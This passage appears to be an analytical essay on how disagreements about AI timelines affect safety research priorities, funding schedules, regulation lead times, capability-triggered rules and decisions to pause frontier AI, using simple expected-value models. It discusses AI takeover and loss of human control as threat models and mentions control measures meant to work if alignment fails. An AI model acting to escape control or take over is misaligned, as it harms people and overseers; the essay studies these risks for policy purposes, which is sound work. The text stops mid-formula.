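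Some slow research may still be useful even if AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could use very incomplete research agendas to direct capable AI systems, instead of leaving more of the direction to the AI. Greenblatt's experience gives this some support. By spring 2026, his setup could complete relatively straightforward safety projects that might take a person between a day and a few weeks, and its biggest weakness was poor judgment about what was worth doing. If a five-year project kept half its value when AI arrived before it was finished, its expected value would be 90% of its full value under Ord's forecast and 75% under Greenblatt's. The argument applies better to theoretical research than to a book or a political career, and it requires a period in which AI can do the research and people can still control it.

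### Models of effort over time

The arguments on both sides of the 2026 exchange had appeared more than a decade earlier. In a 2014 essay, Ord described five effects of doing work against existential risk early or late. One, which he called nearsightedness, is a reason to wait, because people can't see distant problems clearly. A decade of research might address the wrong risk, or produce results that others would have reached anyway.

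The other effects are reasons to start early. A change of course helps more the sooner it happens, education and better organisation bring benefits for longer, and money and movements have more time to grow. Some research also needs many steps in sequence, which extra people can't speed up much, although Ord was least certain of this effect.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much. The median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for a wait of at least 25 years. He recommended a decade of building up the field, followed by more specific research. If the median forecast is 12 years away, nearsightedness about which research will be useful should be a weaker reason to delay.

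Ord later added an argument for early research from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so one more researcher makes a bigger difference. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents two models of this argument. Both compare preparing for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for human-level AI that arrives in the following 50.

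The models assume that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so the benefit of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the total effort. In the first model, today's work has no influence on how much others do later:

value of early-aimed work / value of late-aimed work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁).

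Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of early and late arrival, n₁ and n₂ measure how relevant today's work will be in each case, and r₁ and r₂ are the total effort spent on each problem by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with median answers of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians makes work aimed at early arrival 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though the researchers judged late arrival more than four times as likely.

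The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in all the work done so far produces a lasting 1% increase. The advantage from later neglect then disappears. The ratio becomes

(p₁/p₂) × (h₂/h₁),

where h₁ and h₂ are the amounts of work already done on each problem. The median estimate of h₂/h₁ was 3, which gives 0.66 and makes late-aimed work about 1.5 times as valuable.

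Cotton-Barratt designed the models to be wrong in opposite directions and expected the truth to be a combination of them. The inputs came from only five to eight people. Their estimates of p₁/p₂, which concerns timelines, ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, a factor of ten. They disagreed more about how much work others would do, with estimates of r₂/r₁ ranging from 1.4 to 30, a factor of 21.

Ord's 2026 forecast implies odds of 0.25 for arrival within five years, close to the 2015 median for arrival within 20. If the safety field's yearly effort grows by 10%, it will do 5.2 times as much new work in 15 years as in five. Under the first model, if early-aimed and late-aimed research are equally relevant, Ord's forecast makes early-aimed research 1.3 times as valuable as late-aimed research, or 2.4 times at 20% growth. Under the second model, late-aimed research is four times as valuable if both problems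 have received equal work so far. The second result supports Ord's choice of slow projects, since many of them build organisations, fields and movements that can attract further work.

Funders face a related choice about how fast to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who can buy research or influence over AI developers, or save and earn a return. Research and influence add up to preparedness, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. The best spending schedule is the one that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates. The table gives the approximate share of its money the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

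| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In 2022, the first two medians were 8 and 18 years away, a ratio of 2.25, which is nearly the same as the ratio between Greenblatt's and Ord's. Moving from the earlier median to the later one cuts the spending rate by a little over a quarter if the problem is easy and by more than three-quarters if it is hard. A funder with a hard problem and more time probably does better to save until it can afford enough effort to reach the steep part of the curve.

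Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was actually spending at most 3% a year, so every forecast in the table supported spending more. The funder could agree to increase spending and decide the amount later. Because the numbers depend on the modellers' guesses and on 2022 expectations of how much money the community would have, the overall pattern across the forecasts is more useful than the specific percentages.

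### Work that gains time

People can prepare for early arrival by trying to delay advanced AI instead of speeding up safety research. In another reply to Ord, Michael Dickens accepted the case for broad timelines but denied that the safety community was hedging well against early arrival. He thought it put too much work into alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and too little into delaying advanced AI. The shorter the timeline, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time.

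This argument extends one Dickens had made about other problems. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) listed dangers that would remain even with aligned AI, including misuse, mass unemployment and the mistreatment of AI systems. The usual answer is to research them. In his reply to Ord, Dickens said he had seen almost no explanation in such research of how the problems would be solved if AI arrived soon. He thinks the best answer for short timelines is to pause AI. He also leans towards a pause for longer timelines, but less confidently, because some research might then be worth more.

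The forecast affects this choice. Suppose 100 equally valuable research programmes are starting now, and each needs five years. Under Greenblatt's forecast, each has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and delaying AI by a year would raise that to about 59%. The delay would therefore add nearly nine finished programmes on average, while starting one more programme would add half of one. If a campaign for the delay costs as much as one programme, it is the better choice when its chance of success is above about 6%. Under Ord's forecast, the delay would add only about five percentage points, so the campaign would need about a 15% chance of success.

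Dickens is right that shorter timelines strengthen the case for gaining time, but the choice depends on whether a campaign has any real chance of success, a question he acknowledges. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence and counts international treaties among the slow projects worth pursuing. If such a treaty takes many years to negotiate, short timelines make it more valuable but less likely to take effect in time.

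### What safety leaders would fund

In the February 2026 survey, 59 safety leaders also rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into several risks, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14 on average, a slight preference for fewer resources. Scenarios in which people use AI to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on them. Work on making the future better, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51.

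Respondents whose date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards devoting more resources to misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. This matches Forethought's advice to work on preventing takeover if AI is coming soon and on the quality of the future if it is coming later.

It doesn't prove that timelines caused the difference. People with shorter timelines also tended to see a higher existential risk, although the correlation was weak (−0.25), and either belief could lead someone to favour work on misaligned AI. One critic pointed out that the question was also ambiguous, because some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one, in which more for one risk means less for another. The same critic objected that the event's organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow group and recommended reading that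 argued for more work on human power grabs. The organisers accepted that the group was selected, but thought the reading had less influence than the critic supposed.

Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. This ranking fits Dickens's complaint better than the answers on misaligned AI do, since advocacy and policy can also reduce the risk of takeover. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it "much more".

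### Dividing effort across a community

A community can have good reason to divide its effort between timelines even when each member should specialise. Suppose 100 researchers each prepare for AI arriving either within five years or later, and the benefit in each scenario rises with the logarithm of the number preparing for it. If effort has three times the leverage in the early scenario, the community should choose the number x preparing for early arrival that maximises

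3p ln x + (1 − p) ln(100 − x).

The best share of researchers to assign to early arrival is 3p/(3p + 1 − p). That is 43% under Ord's forecast and 75% under Greenblatt's, so a fourfold difference in odds changes what about a third of the researchers should work on. Under either forecast, using the other's split does as much damage as losing about a fifth of the researchers. Assigning 99 of 100 researchers to early arrival is much worse, equivalent to losing 45 of them under Greenblatt's forecast and 86 under Ord's.

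A new researcher should join whichever side benefits more from an extra person. Dividing a year between the two gives the average of the two values, which can't beat the higher one. If 60 researchers are preparing for early arrival and 40 for late, a newcomer would achieve twice as much on the early side as on the late side by Greenblatt's forecast, and half as much by Ord's. If the split is 80 to 20, the late side is better by both forecasts. The forecasts lead to different advice only when the early side has between 43% and 75% of the researchers.

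Transfer changes these results more than the forecasts do. The table keeps the leverage ratio at 3.

| How well work transfers | Best share preparing for early arrival, Ord's forecast | Best share, Greenblatt's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer either way | 43% | 75% |
| Early-aimed work keeps 60% of its usefulness if AI is late, late-aimed work keeps 20% if AI is early | 93% | 100% |
| Early-aimed work keeps 20%, late-aimed work keeps 60% | 0% | 56% |

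If transfer favours early-aimed work as much as in the second row, nearly everyone should prepare for early arrival under either forecast. If it favours late-aimed work instead, then under Ord's forecast nobody should prepare for early arrival. Researchers could better settle the dispute by checking how useful past safety work was after the field changed than by arguing over whether the median is five years or 12.

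People also differ in what they can do. In the interview, Ord recommends that people who can achieve something now continue, and that those with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution or gaining influence take it. Greenblatt's advice is for most people, or at least most of the available talent, which leaves room for exceptions. Advising a newcomer on whether to choose immediate or decade-long work requires knowing how many people are already doing each, and Ord says the community's full portfolio is hard to know.

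## Timing regulation

A researcher can start a five-year project without waiting for people who disagree about timelines, but a law needs a majority. Legislators who expect powerful AI in 2028 have to vote on the same text, with the same starting date, as those who expect it in 2040. Whether their disagreement matters depends largely on the law's lead time, which includes drafting and passing it, writing technical standards, staffing the authorities and enforcing the rules.

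### How long a rule takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) in April 2021, and the final text dates from June 2024, more than three years later. The Act entered into force that August. Companies and governments then had two years to prepare for its duties on high-risk AI for sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and three years for its duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

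The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the starting date for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The original schedule left too little time because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. For sensitive uses, the time from proposal to first duties is now about six years and seven months.

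Enforcement can take longer still. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the starting date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. If a national authority asks the Commission's AI Office to act against a system the office supervises, the office has four months just to say whether it will. In July 2026 lawmakers were still urging the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff. The office's full enforcement role was due to begin on 2 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026).

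The EU can pass a law much faster when it has to. The postponement took about eight months. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it moved. But that law gave companies more time, while a law that imposed new duties would also need standards and staff.

Voluntary commitments can be even faster. At the end of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House with four commitments but no dates. On 3 December they agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those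 controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord's standards are due four months after signature. The companies save time by writing their own standards, with no authority to enforce them. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline long before anyone audits a model. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock associate a similar approach with libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who would have governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

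The table below gives the chance that each measure would start before an Automated Coder arrives, based on the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts. The percentages are interpolated on a logarithmic scale between each forecaster's published percentiles. The two new laws are hypothetical proposals that the Commission or another government would make in January 2027.

| Measure | Start | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
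|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards under the accord | January 2027 | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| New law as fast as the EU's postponement | September 2027 | 57% | 72% | 85% |
| EU duties for sensitive uses | December 2027 | 47% | 67% | 80% |
| EU duties for regulated products | August 2028 | 29% | 55% | 69% |
| New law as slow as the AI Act | August 2033 | 2% | 27% | 36% |

All three forecasters would expect the accord's standards to arrive in time and the slow law to arrive too late. They differ most over measures that start in 2028. By November all three expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they would now give the later measures a lower chance of arriving in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel would be far more relaxed, because it gave AGI, a more demanding milestone, an overall chance of only about 20% by 2039. That leaves at least an 80% chance that even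 the slow law would start before AGI arrives.

A rule has to take effect before the milestone only if the milestone creates the danger that the rule addresses. The EU's high-risk duties address problems that AI systems already have, such as bias, unreliable behaviour and weak security. Postponing them leaves sensitive uses without that protection for at least 16 months, whichever timeline is correct. Lawmakers did not postpone the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for advanced AI.

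### Who governs when AI arrives

A difference of a few years can also change who is in office. Ord noted in the Forethought essay that Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance in the next. The current president would deal with AI that arrived in 2028, but there could be two changes of president by 2035. The next term is the most likely, but Ord warns against planning as if it were certain, since there is nearly a two-thirds chance that the AI will arrive in some other term.

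Suppose an administration can work on either a voluntary accord or a statute. The accord would take effect immediately but lapse when the president leaves office in January 2029. The statute would take effect only at that point but stay in force. If both give equal protection while in force, the accord would cover 28% of Kokotajlo's distribution and the statute 72%. In the November 2026 estimates, Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, which makes the accord slightly better, while Erdil puts it at about 20%, which makes the statute four times as good.

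Statutes can also change after an election. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, the same month the EU signed the AI Act, and the new Parliament later voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. A rule with a six-year lead time has to keep its support through at least one election.

Ord expects that many government ministers who hear how uncertain the experts are will believe whichever credible timeline suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A minister who will leave office in 2029, for example, has a reason to prefer a forecast of 2030.

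### The value of waiting

The option value of waiting is what a government gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more. It can be large, because early rules are often poorly targeted. When EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, they also corrected several other parts of the AI Act. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could have classed too many systems as high-risk. They replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, because the original burdened small companies. They also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, a use that had become widespread since the Act passed.

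The danger of waiting is that some harms can't be undone. Suppose a government can regulate now or wait until January 2029. If a dangerous AI arrives before then and there is no rule, it does irreversible damage worth 100. A rule passed now would prevent that damage, but it would be badly aimed, and would cost 15 before 2029 and 25 afterwards. If the AI hasn't arrived by 2029, a government that waited can pass a better rule, which prevents the damage for a cost of 10. All these numbers are illustrative. If p is the chance that the AI arrives before 2029, the expected costs are

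regulate now: 15 + 25 = 40

wait: 100p + 10(1 − p).

At a 20% chance, the expected loss from waiting is 28, which is 12 less than from regulating now, so the government should wait. At 50%, the expected loss from waiting is 55, which is 15 more than from regulating now, so it should regulate now. The better choice changes at a one-in-three chance, which lies between Erdil's estimate and Kokotajlo's.

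The two agree if the government can easily replace the early rule in 2029. Regulating now then costs 15 before 2029 and 10 afterwards, a total of 25. The switch point falls to 17%, so both should regulate now. They also agree if the law is so slow that half of the early arrivals would come before the rule took effect. Regulating now would then cost 40 + 50p, which is 50 by one forecast and 65 by the other. Both should then wait and use the time to prepare a better rule, or look for something quicker.

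Much therefore depends on whether governments fix bad rules. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives a discouraging American example. It argues that the drawbacks of the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, were obvious almost from the start, yet hardly anyone tried to improve the law for decades. If a legislature doubts that its successors will correct a rule, it could make the rule expire in 2029 unless they renew it.

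The example also assumes that the later rule will be better, but it might not be. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, worries that AI-driven disruption will cause a political backlash and lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. If the rule passed in 2029 also cost 40, waiting would have no advantage and the government should act now whatever the forecast.

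### When faster progress favours slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that faster progress in AI can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, even though its benefits also grow faster. They model an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology while society gradually learns how risky it is. The best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up. If the technology's potential damage is large and proportional to its productivity, faster growth makes the best path slower.

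A simplified calculation shows how faster growth can make it better to wait. Suppose using a technology this year brings a gain of 1, and waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it is, in which case using it now causes irreversible damage equal to four times next year's productivity. If next year's productivity will be 2, the expected damage is 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, and early use is worthwhile. If faster growth will raise productivity to 3, the expected damage is 1.2, and it is better to wait. But if the damage were fixed at 8, the expected damage would be 0.8 at either rate of growth, and early use would be worthwhile in both cases.

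The case for slower adoption therefore assumes that society learns something by waiting and that the damage is large and grows with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper omitted the word "large" from its summary of the result, so the published version is more cautious. The case for regulation also assumes that companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they cause.

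If two legislators agree on all of this but disagree about growth, the one who expects faster progress should want slower adoption. If they disagree about whether damage grows with productivity, learning that AI is progressing faster than expected could lead one to favor faster adoption and the other to favor slower adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a uniform rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. They tentatively concluded that the best policy could be a tax on machine learning together with restrictions on its use in particular sectors, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*. Such restrictions may take a long time to put in place. EU lawmakers postponed similar restrictions, the high-risk duties, because the detailed standards weren't ready. The model concerns how widely an economy uses a technology, so it is less relevant to a danger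 that appears inside an AI company before anyone else can use the system.

### Rules triggered by capability

Legislators can write a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability, so they don't have to agree in advance on when that will happen. Someone who expects that level in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2040 can both vote for the rule. If the later forecast is right, the rule imposes little burden before 2040.

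They still have to agree on the level, and to leave enough time between the trigger and the danger for the rule to take effect. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of R hours, the horizon doubles every d months, and the rule needs L months to take effect once something triggers it. If measurements might understate the true horizon by a factor of e, the rule should start at a measured horizon of

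R / (e × 2^(L/d)).

The table assumes that the danger begins at a horizon of one year of human work, or 2,000 hours. It uses 2.3 for e, which is the possible systematic error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's horizons.

| Time from trigger to effect | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 517 hours | 646 hours |
| 12 months | 109 hours | 265 hours |
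| 24 months | 14 hours | 81 hours |

The forecasters' disagreement about timelines still affects which trigger they would choose, because they assume different doubling times, but how much it matters depends on how quickly the rule can take effect. Their triggers would differ by only 25% with a three-month delay, but by a factor of six with a two-year delay. In the second case, the lower trigger may be useless because AI has already reached it. The best 50% horizon was about 12 hours in spring 2026 and has grown quickly since.

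Measurement may be a bigger obstacle. The interval around that 12-hour estimate was so wide that a rule with a 14-hour trigger could have taken effect much too early or much too late. All but one of the triggers in the table are also above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. A legislature could choose a lower trigger to be safe, but then companies would bear the costs earlier, which brings back the argument about badly aimed rules. Companies would also have a reason to report scores just below the trigger, so an independent group would have to run the tests.

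Governments can reduce these problems by preparing in advance, so that a rule takes effect soon after its trigger. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They called this "pacing" the frontier. The Institute for Progress concluded that some preparation is warranted despite the uncertainty, but objected that "pacing" could mean many different policies. It also cautioned against deciding lightly to slow AI down, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits.

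The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The government decides when companies may go beyond that level. The group had earlier published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. It now suggests that it may be better to start with domestic rules and then seek an international agreement. It expects American rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

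Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). For someone who expects superintelligence in 2027, that is a delay of 13 years. Someone whose median forecast is 2040 thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence wouldn't arrive before then anyway, in which case the plan would change nothing. This second person would see smaller benefits in the plan but also smaller drawbacks, so timelines alone don't determine which of the two should support it.

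Pacing also needs to be in place early enough. If Congress took as long to pass a pacing law as the EU took to draft and pass the AI Act, a bill introduced in January 2027 would become law in about March 2030. In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. By that forecast, a capability limit would need to pass much faster than the AI Act did, or start as an agreement among companies.

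### Policies that suit both forecasts

People with very different expectations can still support the same rules. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement by two groups that disagree strongly, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. At the time, Kokotajlo and two others who wrote *AI 2027* had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

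The two groups nevertheless endorsed these policies:

- investing in alignment research, and developing ways to control AI systems that work even if alignment fails
- keeping current AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions
- requiring AI companies to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits during and after training
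- protecting whistleblowers and independent safety researchers
- building technical expertise in government to track and evaluate AI
- helping useful AI products spread through the economy, without forcing them into everything
- watching for rapid, secret improvements in AI inside companies

Most of these measures cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so their switch points are low. In the two-period example, suppose an audit requirement would cost 5 before 2029 and halve the damage from an early arrival. The requirement would be better than doing nothing until 2029 if the chance of early arrival was above 10%, so people with forecasts of 20% and 50% should both support it. Some of the measures, such as government expertise, would also help both groups find out who is right.

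Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast was poor, since AI solved a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. The groups' agreement on audits and whistleblower protection still holds, because the error does not weaken the case for either.

Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens once AI can automate AI research. *AI 2027* predicts rapid gains in ability, while they expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to slow progress. *AI 2027* also predicts that every method of control other than alignment will fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as much more urgent than they do. It accepts that giving AI important responsibilities might eventually make sense, after rigorous evidence that the AI is safe.

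*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, explicitly disagrees with them about timing. It disputes, among other claims, that society can give "speculative" risks low priority and that it shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. Both groups support audits now, but their positions would lead to different choices about any expensive measure with a long lead time.

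The joint statement doesn't propose slowing AI down, but eight months later Kokotajlo's group called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the risks, that delay would sacrifice far more than audits would. Even audits have proved hard to require. The statement called for independent auditors to evaluate AI systems regularly, but under the accord companies voluntarily commit only to hiring an auditor by the end of 2026, more than a year after the statement.

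## Deciding whether an AI company should slow down

An AI company can stop much faster than a legislature can force it to. OpenAI can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Lead time therefore matters less for a company's decision to slow down than it does for laws. People disagree about whether stopping now would do more good than harm, and a person's timeline poorly predicts their answer.

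Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed this on 27 November 2026. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that they differ mainly in how likely they think a "software-only singularity" is. In that scenario, AI systems keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

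The odds at 50% are four times the odds at 20%, a difference of 1.4 in natural log-odds. They are nine times the odds at 10%, a difference of 2.2.

### What a pause costs and prevents

Suppose a pause does harm C and prevents harm L if the acceleration comes. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of the acceleration is above C/L, so Kokotajlo and Erdil should disagree only if C/L is between 20% and 50%, or between 10% and 50% on Erdil's lower figure. If L is the loss of human control of the future, a pause of a year or so would have to be remarkably harmful to be even a tenth as bad, so by this simple model both should probably want one.

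Some people do think a pause would do that much harm. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends in the short run on investment, which would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. A pause would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, and wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, by contrast, Grace (2026) thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from stopping it too little, and that people are very unlikely to forget about such a useful technology. If a pause had a 30% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent pause would be as bad as losing control, C/L would be at least 30% and the two forecasters should disagree about pausing. If the chance were 1%, this risk alone would not stop either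 forecaster from pausing.

The simple model also leaves out two things. A pause prevents a catastrophe only if the acceleration would have ended in one and the pause changes that. It also delays the benefits of superintelligence, but only if superintelligence was on its way. A fuller test is to pause if

p × (h × e × L − D) > C,

where p is the chance of the acceleration, h is the chance that it ends in catastrophe without a pause, and e is the share of that risk the pause removes. D is the cost of delaying the benefits, and C now covers only costs that arise on any timeline, such as lost revenue.

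If L is the death of everyone alive, we can roughly estimate D. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or a little under 1% of the world's population. If superintelligence could have saved them all, D is about 1 for a one-year delay, on a scale where L is 100. The table assumes that C is 2 and gives the lowest value of p at which a one-year pause is worthwhile.

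| Chance that the acceleration ends in catastrophe | Pause removes 10% of the risk | Pause removes 30% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 30% | never worthwhile | 25% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |

Forecasts of 20% and 50% lead to different choices in only two of the six cases. In three others, no timeline, however short, would justify the pause. In the last case, even Erdil's lower forecast of 20% would justify it.

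Patel calls the probability of the acceleration their main disagreement. He says another important crux is how well future AIs would treat people whom they vastly outnumbered and outthought, and whether the mostly nice behaviour of current AIs is good evidence about that. This is a disagreement about h. Kokotajlo said that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control within a couple of years. If his p is 60%, his h must be above 83% for loss of control to be more likely than not. Erdil's h isn't known, but if it were 10%, he would refuse to pause even with Kokotajlo's timeline. If Kokotajlo thought a pause would remove 30% of the risk, he would want one even with Erdil's timeline. Swapping one estimate at a time shows which belief causes a disagreement, and with these numbers the difference in timelines doesn't cause this one.

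Dario Amodei's position is further evidence. In 2025 his timeline was two or three years, yet on 30 November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. In the model, these are claims about e, D and h, and none depends on when AI arrives.

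### Pausing now or later

Timelines matter more for deciding when to pause. Erdil thinks it is too early, which leaves room for pausing later. His reason is probably the one in Patel's advertisement for the episode: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Suppose the industry will get only one chance to pause, because the public won't support a second attempt. Let a late pause remove k times as much risk as an early one, and let m be the chance that the acceleration comes first and nobody manages to stop it. Waiting is better if

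m < 1 − 1/k.

Erdil's 10–20% over three years is about 3–7% a year if spread evenly. Another forecaster, Paul Christiano, thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. These forecasts are for different milestones, but they roughly indicate what m each person would use to choose between pausing now and pausing in a year. If a late pause removes 20% more risk than pausing now, the switch point is 17%, so Erdil should wait and the other two should pause now. If it removes 75% more, the switch point is 43% and Christiano should wait as well. If it removes four times as much, all three should wait.

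A late pause could remove more risk because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves, with better AI to help them. Christiano doubts that companies could carry one out. He heads the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself when he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that security at the leading companies is too weak. If a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. China could take the superintelligence while AI progress was accelerating, and slowing down would then be too dangerous for the companies even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano therefore wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

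He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go at full speed without precautions. If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, 10% out of 33% implies an h of about 30%. At that value, the table above implies that a pause would have to remove well over a tenth of the risk to be worthwhile. A pause that prevented theft might do so. The summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a higher figure, a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

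The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development soon, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. After METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They share Christiano's worry about theft, and think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps the model itself.

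Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, is less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he has seen no plan for making superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it that soon, and concludes that "we need more time". He also says that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

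That standard rules out some plans built for long timelines and some built for short ones. A company that expects to spend five years solving alignment before it builds anything dangerous has no plan for an acceleration in 2027. If the acceleration comes in 2031 instead, a company that paused in 2027 with no plan for 2028 could already have used up its lead and the public's patience. Better security meets the standard because a company needs it before a late pause and benefits from it on any timeline. But it costs money and slows down research, so a company still has to compare it with other safety work.

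### How long a pause should last

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether to pause, but the length of a pause also matters. Bostrom calculates the best length, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, which is a yearly death rate of 1/40. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine cuts the rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, about 1/1,400, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. With these numbers, launching superintelligence at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching it, as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, more than the 40 they have now.

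But people can also wait for the risk to fall. Let p₀ be the risk today, and suppose that safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so that r = −ln(1 − g). The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln [p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

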